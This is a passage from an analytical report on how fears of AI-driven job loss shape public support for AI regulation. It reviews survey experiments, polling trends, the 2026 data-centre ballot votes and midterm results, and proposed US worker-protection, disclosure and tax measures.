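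In every country, the effect of new jobs roughly cancelled or outweighed the effect of unemployment risk, even though the risk fell on people like the respondent and the new jobs could go to anyone. People therefore seem to consider net job loss when they see losses and gains together. They rarely see both together outside a survey, so political reactions to real layoffs could still depend on gross job losses.

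Other features of the algorithm could matter more than jobs. Germans were less likely than average to prohibit an algorithm that was fair, easy to understand and careful with personal data, even if it brought a high risk of unemployment and no new jobs. People in every country studied were at least as likely as average to prohibit an algorithm that was unfair, hard to understand and careless with personal data, even if it created jobs and threatened none.

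Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, so the percentages show which features people object to most, not how many people want a ban. Ehret also asked people to rate each algorithm separately, with similar results. The samples were small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and the Indian sample was mostly educated men in cities. In 2019 few respondents could have used anything like ChatGPT.

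*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger survey of 24,493 people in South Korea, the United States and nine European countries. Demand for strict regulation of AI at work was highest in scenarios where AI eliminated jobs without increasing firms' profits. It fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenarios changed answers across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters responded to them as much as other voters did.

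Surprisingly, respondents did not want the strictest rules when profits rose, as would be expected if they mainly resented companies that grow rich by dismissing staff. They may have assumed that some of the profit would reach them through taxes or investment, or found it worse to lose jobs without any gain in return. In either case, their answers look more like a weighing of benefits against harms than anger at employers. That may change when real companies announce record profits and layoffs in the same week. The survey took place before the AI-attributed layoffs of 2026, although Sacchi and Buzzelli's article dates it to spring 2024 in one place and 2024 to 2025 in another.

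Voters may also care about how AI affects prices. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada that varied the effects on jobs and prices. In every scenario, price changes affected people's answers at least as much as job changes did. Everyone buys things, but most workers don't expect to lose their jobs soon. If AI makes insurance or legal advice much cheaper, voters may tolerate considerable job loss. AI companies could also warn that a rule would raise prices, as opponents of the 2009 climate bill did about energy. This may work better for them than warning about job losses, because they employ so few people.

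### Job losses from AI and from offshoring

Magistro and colleagues also compared generative AI with offshoring. Overall, people preferred AI. The preference was strongest among Democrats, while Republicans and Canadians gave more varied answers.

Other experiments also suggest that job losses cause less anger when technology is the reason. A team led by political scientist Leonardo Baccini found that Americans were more likely to turn to authoritarian leaders when companies moved jobs abroad than when they automated them, according to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026). Sophie Borwein and colleagues found in 2024 that automation and AI did less than offshoring to increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers, as Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*.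 The paper *AI labor politics* cites several studies that found no "rage against the machine" over robots or AI.

People can be less angry and still want something done. In experiments that Baccini presented at Duke University's *PE/PI Workshop*, information about jobs displaced by AI increased support for government involvement in the United States and Mexico. In the United States, it also weakened people's belief that markets provide economic security. AI did not divide people by skill level as trade had.

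The experiments on leaders are poor evidence of whether voters support AI rules, because a voter can want a tax on automation without wanting a strongman to impose it. They are more useful for understanding elections. If promising to protect workers from AI wins a candidate fewer votes than promising to protect them from offshoring, candidates have less reason to make AI their main issue, even when most of their voters would support a law regulating it.

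### Watching AI do the job, and using it

Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the core task they did most often, with a different video for each occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Support for the restrictive policies presumably rose. This experiment comes close to testing whether disruption will strengthen regulation, because each worker saw a specific threat to their own job instead of reading that AI might take some people's jobs.

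In an earlier experiment by Aina Gallego and colleagues, information about the risks of technology similarly made people keener to slow technological change, but no keener to compensate workers. Yet in a series of studies, Baobao Zhang found that learning about the risk of automation, even to their own jobs, changed people's factual beliefs but not the policies they supported. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, review both results and suggest that reading about a technology may have too little effect, because real exposure often changes behaviour when information does not. Watching a video of AI doing one's own work is probably somewhere between reading about the technology and real exposure to it.

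Threatened workers may want to restrict AI rather than take money for the loss because a job provides more than a wage. *What is Work For* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their job if guaranteed an income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered up to 120% of it. Only a little over a quarter were motivated mainly by money. Workers who valued their job for other reasons were spread evenly across income groups and between office and manual work. They would still lose something if AI replaced them, even if the government covered all their pay. This makes Anelli's result easier to understand, though it doesn't prove that these workers would support AI regulation.

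Using AI seems to have the opposite effect from watching it. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two texts and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The ChatGPT users were no more worried about being replaced and became more positive about the technology, although the researchers had predicted that they would become more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to AI. The users were also less likely to support government limits on AI or to see it as a threat to humanity. They became more supportive of progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

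Haslberger and colleagues' explanation is that users expected AI to help them personally but harm other people, and wanted the government to look after those people. They did not register this explanation in advance, so their experiment is weaker evidence for it than for the change in attitudes. Social scientists call concern for society as a whole "sociotropic", as opposed to self-interested. Heinrich and Witko (2025) argue in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* that both motives probably shape attitudes to regulating AI.

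The two experiments may have produced different results because Anelli's workers watched a model do their task without them, while Haslberger's respondents did the task themselves with a model's help. A copywriter who uses AI to write faster may therefore want fewer limits on it until her employer decides that it can replace her. If AI tools spread faster than layoffs, support for restrictions could fall for some years before it rises. The comparison is limited, though, because everyone in the British sample already had a ChatGPT account, which in 2023 made them early adopters, and the models of that time were much less able to replace a worker.

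The drop in concern about a threat to humanity matters especially for AI safety regulation. The good experience with AI seems to have reduced worry about it in general, including about dangers the experience had no bearing on. Someone who gets useful help with an email, for example, learns almost nothing about whether a more powerful model could help make a pathogen.

### Whether warnings about jobs lead people to act

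Battiston and colleagues tested whether politicians could mobilise voters by talking about AI and jobs. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. One group read an optimistic statement by a fictional politician, who said that AI and automation would create jobs and promised to promote them. A second group read a pessimistic statement, in which the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. A third group read a balanced statement that combined the two, and a control group read nothing.

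In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three online petitions, which matched the three statements. Reading a statement changed these answers by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
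|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention from 64% to about 71%. It mostly affected people who had been optimistic about AI, and it did not make respondents more worried about their own jobs, which suggests they were thinking about society. But demand for intervention did not clearly lead to demand for particular policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for stronger regulation, redistribution and education.

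The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition, but the pessimistic one made no clear difference, so the paper's subtitle is only partly right that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". A politician who warns about job losses can apparently win agreement but not active support. Politicians or companies that talk about AI's benefits can reduce the pressure to regulate, since the optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points.

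Even these effects had disappeared about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people and found no differences in the policies that the groups supported. Reading a few paragraphs from an invented politician is a weak substitute for hearing a campaign's message for months, and an American election and the collapse of the German government had happened between the two surveys. But the follow-up shows that a shift of 6.7 points right after reading something is weak evidence of opinion on polling day.

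Almost 43% of all survey respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when they received a link to Change.org at the end, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said yes. The researchers calculate that 3% of the population would still amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but that assumes everyone would receive the link and respond as the paid participants did. Signing a petition also takes far less effort than joining a campaign or changing one's vote, so polls that show large majorities for AI rules may greatly overstate how many people would act to get them.

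The statements generally moved people towards the balanced petition, but they were more polarising for people who were out of work and not studying, and for those in occupations highly exposed to AI. This could matter because the first group will grow if AI layoffs spread. The researchers checked many subgroups, though, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Whether support will divide by party

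Party loyalty has so far mattered less for AI than for climate change, but it could come to matter more. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians how they expected AI to affect jobs, prices and product quality. Using latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, the researchers found four sets of beliefs. People who saw AI as a threat favoured policies to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans, while optimists favoured helping workers adapt, for example through retraining. These beliefs were also related to political party.

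In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro divides people more simply, into "complementers" and "substituters". Complementers, who tend to be liberal, expect AI to raise workers' productivity and lower prices. Substituters, who tend to be conservative, expect it to replace workers. They are more likely to favour robot taxes, but also restrictions on immigration.

In the United States, many of the voters most worried about being replaced may support a president who has rejected new AI rules. Their worry could push Republicans towards rules that protect jobs from AI. Or it could lead only to more limits on immigration, which the party already supports, as happened with the visa fee for foreign programmers.

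But the division is only partial. In the same research project, supporters of all parties ranked retraining first and greater regulatory oversight second among responses to job losses. Sacchi and Buzzelli's scenarios also shifted opinion on both sides. In a seven-country experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found that left-right ideology did not predict support for regulating AI. These findings are compatible if most people support regulation in general but disagree about what it should do. The seven-country average could also hide a partisan gap that exists mainly in America.

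The belief groups come from a survey rather than an experiment, so they don't show that expecting job losses causes people to want bans. Someone who distrusts technology companies might both expect layoffs and want bans. Politicians can also create new divisions, as Republican leaders may have done over climate policy.

### What people want from AI safety regulation

Most of these experiments measure support for job protection or for AI regulation in general. Lundgren and Tallberg came closer to measuring support for safety. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents chose between paired proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, left control to the government or to technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

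People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first than if it put innovation first. The other two features had only about a quarter as much effect. Because people had to choose one of two proposals, the 12-point gap means that they chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This understates the preference for safety, because some pairs presumably contained two proposals with the same priority, so safety could not decide between them. If that was true of half the pairs, people chose safety over innovation about 62% of the time in the other half.

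Some respondents may have taken "safety" to include safety from being laid off when they considered AI in the workplace. But the preference was about equally strong for AI in policing and warfare, the experiment's other two settings, where that reading is much less natural.

Occupation had no significant association with support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to suggest that people in all occupations share the concern about losing jobs. But concern about jobs may equally have little to do with why people want regulation. People outside the labour force, the comparison group, were about as supportive as those with jobs to lose. Support also rose with age, even though the clearest job losses from AI so far are among workers in their early twenties. If losing work to AI were the main reason to want regulation, one would expect support to fall with age. However, broad occupational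 categories would hide differences between, say, programmers and surgeons, and few people in any category had lost a job to AI by December 2025.

None of the proposals mentioned employment, so the experiment can't show whether people would still put safety first if a company warned that a testing requirement would eliminate 5,000 jobs. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg think people there may place more value on growth driven by technology, partly because the two countries are at an earlier stage of development. That would fit the idea that people who feel a greater need for growth give safety less priority, but the evidence is weak because India and China could differ from the other countries in many other ways.

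Other surveys suggest that support for restricting AI is broad, but they don't test whether job losses change it. The University of Amsterdam's *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation* (2025) reports that people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the US generally don't favour deregulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. These policies are much closer to AI safety regulation than an automation tax is. But the survey didn't vary what people heard about jobs, so it can't show whether mass layoffs would raise or lower support for these policies.

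Anelli's experiment varied the threat to people's jobs and distinguished AI regulation from an automation tax. But a worker who has just watched a model do her job might support "AI regulation" because she hopes it will stop her employer from using the model, rather than because she wants developers to test the model.

Surveys are also a poor way to detect crowding out, because questions about AI make respondents think about AI. Someone who loses a job could keep preferring safety to innovation in every experiment, yet never consider AI safety when choosing a candidate.

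Officials may also differ from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Most legislators belong to that group. Still, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, reports that 72% of the officials supported regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. It also reports that 76% supported retraining for workers at risk from automation, while 58% opposed a universal basic income. The survey did not make officials choose between safety rules and retraining, but a legislature with a tight budget and a few weeks left in its session might have to.

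## How the backlash against AI has shown up in polls and elections

Americans became more concerned about AI before many employers cited it for layoffs. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has hardly changed since and was 52% again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center figures in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026). If layoffs were driving public concern, it should have kept rising as employers attributed more layoffs to AI.

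### Support for regulation since 2023

The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026). In both years, only 5% expected more jobs.

Two shorter series of polls measure support for regulation itself. The polling company YouGov found in September 2024 that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from a year earlier. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter rules, includes that figure in its collection of polls, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). The more recent series appears in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group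 Navigator Research.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Want more regulation of the AI industry (YouGov) | 57% (2023) | 72% (September 2024) |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| AI is a top-five priority for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) |

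Support for regulation therefore rose while AI-attributed layoffs were growing. But YouGov recorded a much larger rise in 2023–2024, when employers cited AI for fewer than 15,000 job cuts a year. Navigator's six-point rise is also modest, since the margin of error on the difference would be around four points with about 1,000 people in each survey.

Navigator let people choose five issues, and the share who included AI tripled in ten months, while 61% of respondents chose inflation and the cost of living. This is the opposite of what would happen if economic worries were crowding out concern about AI. But it is only a partial test, because people could add AI to their list without dropping inflation, and because unemployment was low. Attention to the climate fell when unemployment was rising.

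Support also seems to extend to AI safety regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey that Public Citizen cites, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of its rivals in technology, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that answer. In an Ipsos poll in March 2026, almost 75% wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI. Neither question required a choice between safety and jobs.

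People can want AI regulated without trusting the government to do it well. In February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans, a reversal that probably has more to do with who is president than with AI.

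### How people answer questions about jobs

The most detailed poll on job fears comes from a firm that tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats. In March 2026 it surveyed 6,594 people for Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*:

| Worry | Concerned |
|---|---|
| The government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses | 79% |
| Young people will find fewer jobs because of AI | 79% |
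| AI will eliminate industries faster than new ones appear | 77% |
| AI will drive down wages for people like them | 72% |
| They or a relative will lose a job to AI within a year | 56% |
| They or a relative will lose a job within a year | 52% |

People worried more about the country and the young than about their own families, which fits the experiments in which concern for society mattered more than self-interest. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The figure in the fifth row is higher than the one in the sixth, even though losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job, so mentioning AI seems to have made people more worried.

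Blue Rose also asked which of two goals the government should put first. Most people (58%) chose helping workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits, while 20% chose giving the companies incentives to keep innovating and outcompete the world. Trump voters also favored helping workers, by 50% to 24%. The margins were wide partly because the pro-innovation answer said that companies might "profit while eliminating jobs in the US", which few people would endorse happily. The choice was between workers and profits, so the answers don't show how much innovation people would give up, or whether they would accept weaker safety rules in return for job protection.

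When the firm asked how to protect people from AI job losses, 54% wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs and only 17% wanted it to give people money. This matches the earlier finding that many workers value their jobs for more than the pay.

Despite these fears, AI ranked only 29th of the 39 issues Blue Rose tracked, although it had risen more than any other. Most people were worried about AI in early 2026, but few treated it as a reason to choose a candidate.

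### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have covered other kinds of development.

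Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures and Illinois had seven. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned all data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Voters had begun to pass such measures earlier in the year. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure to require voter approval for special tax districts worth more than $10 million, which can help to finance data centres. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls it the first measure of its kind. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres. The developer had withdrawn in March, and nobody formally opposed the ban. After the vote, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned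 that the area now looked "closed for business", according to Governing. This familiar argument about lost investment came too late to influence the vote.

The country is less united than 40 out of 41 suggests, because residents are most likely to force a vote where a developer has proposed something they dislike. But opposition is also common elsewhere. In October, 71% of Ohioans polled by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on new construction, Trapnell reports. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

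### Why AI ranked last with voters who opposed data centres

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1%. But when it asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said at an event Mills describes.

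Other polls disagree just as sharply about how much AI mattered:

| Pollster and question | Result |
|---|---|
| NBC, October: most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election: what drove your vote | 1% chose AI |
| Network exit polls: how much data centres mattered to your vote | over half said they were at least a major factor |

The NBC and exit-poll results come from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine.

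These results are compatible because the questions measure salience differently. Suppose 55 out of 100 voters consider data centres a major factor, but all 55 care more about the cost of living. A pollster who asks the 100 voters to rate data centres will report 55%, while one who asks for their single most important issue will report zero for data centres. A similar gap appeared in May, when 71% of registered voters in a Napolitan News Service (2026) survey said a candidate's views on data centres were at least somewhat important to their vote. Within days, in Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), only 1% of likely voters in competitive House districts named AI as the top priority for Congress.

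In a local ballot measure, people vote on a single issue, so someone who rarely thinks about data centres can still vote against one without compromising on immigration or health care. In a race for Congress, she has to choose a candidate with a whole set of positions. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

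The economy was the top issue in those races. About four in ten voters called it the most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In a Pew survey a month earlier, 84% of registered voters said the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

The rating questions probably exaggerate AI's importance by mentioning it. Cygnal's question about a crackdown has a similar flaw, because its wording implies that Democrats should crack down on someone. But asking for a single top issue understates AI's importance, because an issue can be third on many voters' lists and still sway those who are undecided.

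Officials' beliefs about how important AI is to voters may matter more than either number. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The November results may have changed their minds, even if voters' priorities have changed much less.

### What people dislike about data centres

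Opposition to data centres differs from anger about losing work to AI. Candidates who criticised data centres online complained about electricity costs, land, water and the lack of jobs, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, which cites a Washington Post analysis of posts from 2024 to 2026.

According to *Reason*, voters' main concern about data centres is higher electricity prices. This would help explain why opposition spread in a year when many people were struggling with bills. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports on a poll in which people's support for a nearby data centre depended most on whether they expected it to make their community a better place to live. Both could be right, since the reason people give most often need not be the one that best predicts their support.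 That expectation is also vague enough to include noise, traffic, pollution and jobs.

Voters told Newsweek that they worried about water use, large sites and noise from cooling systems. Americans grew more concerned about AI's effect on the environment in the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

On jobs, opponents of data centres complain that the buildings employ too few people, rather than that AI will replace workers. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". The promise of jobs still persuades some voters. In a Napolitan News Service survey in May, 41% chose a candidate who would ban new data centres because of their energy and water use, and 42% chose one who would build them for jobs and tax revenue. In the same survey, 49% favoured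 a data centre in their community. Gallup's result that month was very different, perhaps because Gallup asked about an AI data centre and Napolitan asked only about a "data center".

Polls suggest that many voters distrust data centre deals. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), found that in July 77% of registered voters were concerned that taxpayers would be forced to subsidise data centres without knowing the full cost, and 75% were concerned that companies would negotiate deals without enough public input. ARI campaigns for AI rules, and it described each problem in wording likely to cause concern. Some members of Cygnal's focus groups also wondered whether data centres would help companies to spy on them.

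A voter with any of these motives might accept a data centre that paid for its own power plant, used recycled water or hired more local people, even though none of those concessions would make AI models safer or protect copywriters' jobs.

Fear of AI may still explain some of the opposition to data centers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw them, though he also considers people's objections reasonable. Towns can vote on a building but not on whether a company releases a new model. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard less about particular harms than about a world changing too fast and slipping out of people's control. Comparing these votes with votes on warehouses or power stations of a similar size would show how much of the opposition is about AI.

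### Candidates who ran on AI

The most consequential result was in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to keep a moratorium on data-centre construction until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Texas accounts for 41% of the new US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 (Curi's *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (2026)). Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)). In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers".

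It's hard to tell how much data centres contributed to the results, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and won control of Congress. Even Reason, which argues that the issue hurt Republicans, says it would be silly to credit such lopsided results to a single issue.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had voting records and statements that favoured faster AI adoption. This is weak evidence of a backlash unless we know how many of the Republicans who won had similar records. If 87% of all House Republicans did, we would expect 13 out of 15 by chance. Republicans in Congress support data centres much more than Democrats do, so supporters of data centres will lose seats in any year when Republicans do badly.

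Some evidence suggests that the issue didn't help candidates who emphasised it. Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, according to an analysis that Reason cites. Reason argues that Democrats could not distinguish themselves on the issue because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Both Abbott, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won, had grown more sceptical of them before the election. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the issue mainly where they expected to struggle.

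A Hart Research exit poll of voters in competitive races gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to use the issue, sponsored the poll. On AI policy more generally, 51% of adults had agreed with neither party in July, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

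Few races directly tested support for AI regulation. The closest tests were in House districts in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania, where Democratic groups ran advertisements attacking Republicans for voting in 2025 to block state AI laws. Curi reports that Democrats won those seats. But the groups chose districts that were already competitive, so judging whether the advertisements helped would require a comparison with similar districts that had none. Supporters of AI safety regulation such as Manny Rutinel in Colorado also won or were ahead, though Alex Bores, another supporter, had lost his primary in New York. These results suggest that supporting AI regulation did not ruin a candidate's chances in 2026. Supporting the industry may have carried some risk, and money did not reliably remove it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the industry's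 super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat sponsoring an AI safety bill, goes much further in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). She considers it obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won, and she calls for national safety legislation. Her evidence is the ballot measures and the exit polls. Both were mostly about data centres, so they are weak evidence that voters demanded independent audits of AI developers. The polls on safety rules would support her better.

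Anger at the technology industry also had limits. California's Proposition 40, a proposed 5% wealth tax on billionaires, was heading for defeat the morning after the election, though technology leaders had spent heavily against it and Governor Newsom had also opposed it.

### South Korea

Job losses from automation don't have to make a country afraid of AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern was lower than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question in 2025. In South Korea, only 16% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans, although South Korean factories use more robots per worker than those of any other country.

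South Korea nevertheless passed a general AI law in December 2024, so widespread public alarm is evidently not necessary for AI legislation. It hasn't been sufficient in the United States, where concern is three times as high but there is still no general AI law. One country's experience isn't enough to explain why, and the Korean figure predates most of the layoffs attributed to AI in 2026.

### Job fears and the other things that happened in 2026

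Public opinion hardened against AI in 2026 while employers were citing AI for more layoffs, but several other events in the same months could also have caused the shift. AI companies disclosed incidents involving their own systems, the heads of several leading developers publicly asked for a slowdown, and living costs remained a serious worry. Concern about petrol prices rose sharply after January (Oliphant, 2026, *Americans' evaluations of the economy remain negative*).

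The timing of the rise in concern about AI fits the executives' warnings and the election campaign better than the layoffs. Job cuts attributed to AI hit a record in May, but the share of Americans who named AI as a top-five priority in Navigator's surveys rose only from 7% in December to 11% in August. It reached 16% in September, when the executives made their appeals, and 21% in early October, a month before the election. Job fears could still have contributed, because news of layoffs may take months to affect opinion. The executives had also been warning about both unemployment and catastrophe, so even knowing who heard which speech might not separate the two worries.

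Job losses are also only one of the reasons people give for worrying about AI. When Navigator asked people for the two things about AI that worried them most, 44% chose safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. The economy, which covered both job losses and a stock-market crash, was chosen by 35%, as were effects on society such as fake content. These answers suggest that support for regulation would not disappear if the fear of layoffs did, though someone who chose safety because of scams may not care whether developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.

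Among Americans who felt uneasy about their finances or the national economy, 49% were mainly anxious about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident. The uneasy group may fear that AI will take their jobs, or they may be gloomier about most things.

Comparing age groups gives better evidence of whether fear of losing work causes concern about AI. Adults over 65 are the least likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, at 63%, but the most likely to be more concerned than excited about it, at 59%, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). Most of them have retired, so something other than their own jobs must explain much of their concern. Among adults under 30, concern has risen by 24 points since 2021, to 55%, and the share who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would eliminate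 the careers they were training for. Fear of losing work is a more plausible cause of the rise among young adults, who have also had the clearest employment losses.

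## Which AI rules public anger over jobs produces

Legislators have proposed very different responses to the fear of losing work to AI, and the cheapest have advanced furthest. By December 2026, employers in New York and Connecticut had to disclose whether AI played a part in a mass layoff, and California had passed a similar rule. Congress had not passed any of the bills that would pay or retrain people who lose their jobs to AI.

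| Response | Main federal proposals | What had passed | Were job fears a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation and training | Longer unemployment benefits; industry-funded training | Nothing federal | Yes |
| Disclosure of AI in layoffs | Reports to the Department of Labor | Rules in three states | Yes |
| Taxes on AI firms or public stakes in them | A 50% tax on AI companies' stock; a tax on data centres | Nothing federal; an electricity tax on data centres in Virginia | Yes in Congress; mainly the budget in Virginia |
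| Limits on data centres | A national moratorium | Many local bans and moratoriums | Sometimes |
| AI safety regulation | Independent evaluation of large developers; a ban on superintelligence | Laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut | Rarely |

### Paying workers, counting layoffs and taxing companies

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has drafted the most detailed plan for compensation. His *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefit. Workers could draw it for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, and people displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The draft also includes an allowance for gig workers and others whom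 ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), Wyden cites "the looming fear of AI job losses" and proposes a tax on data-centre operators to help fund aid for workers.

Senator Mark Kelly has a similar bill that would make the technology industry pay for training and a stronger safety net. Many other worker bills in Congress would also create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

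Disclosure has attracted support from both parties, perhaps because it costs little and forbids nothing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote his bill on reporting AI-related layoffs with Mark Warner, a Democrat, and the House version also has a Republican sponsor. Connecticut followed New York in October 2026 and requires employers who give notice of a mass layoff to say whether the cuts "are related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence" or other technological change, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. California's rule takes effect in July 2027. California will also publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology and study how AI affects hiring, Giella reports.

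Proposals to tax AI companies or take a share of them would cost the industry much more. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% tax on AI companies' stock, which would go into a public wealth fund, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and AI infrastructure. In June, President Trump was preparing to discuss with AI companies' leaders whether the government should take stakes in their companies, an idea that Garekar describes as a possible answer to job losses.

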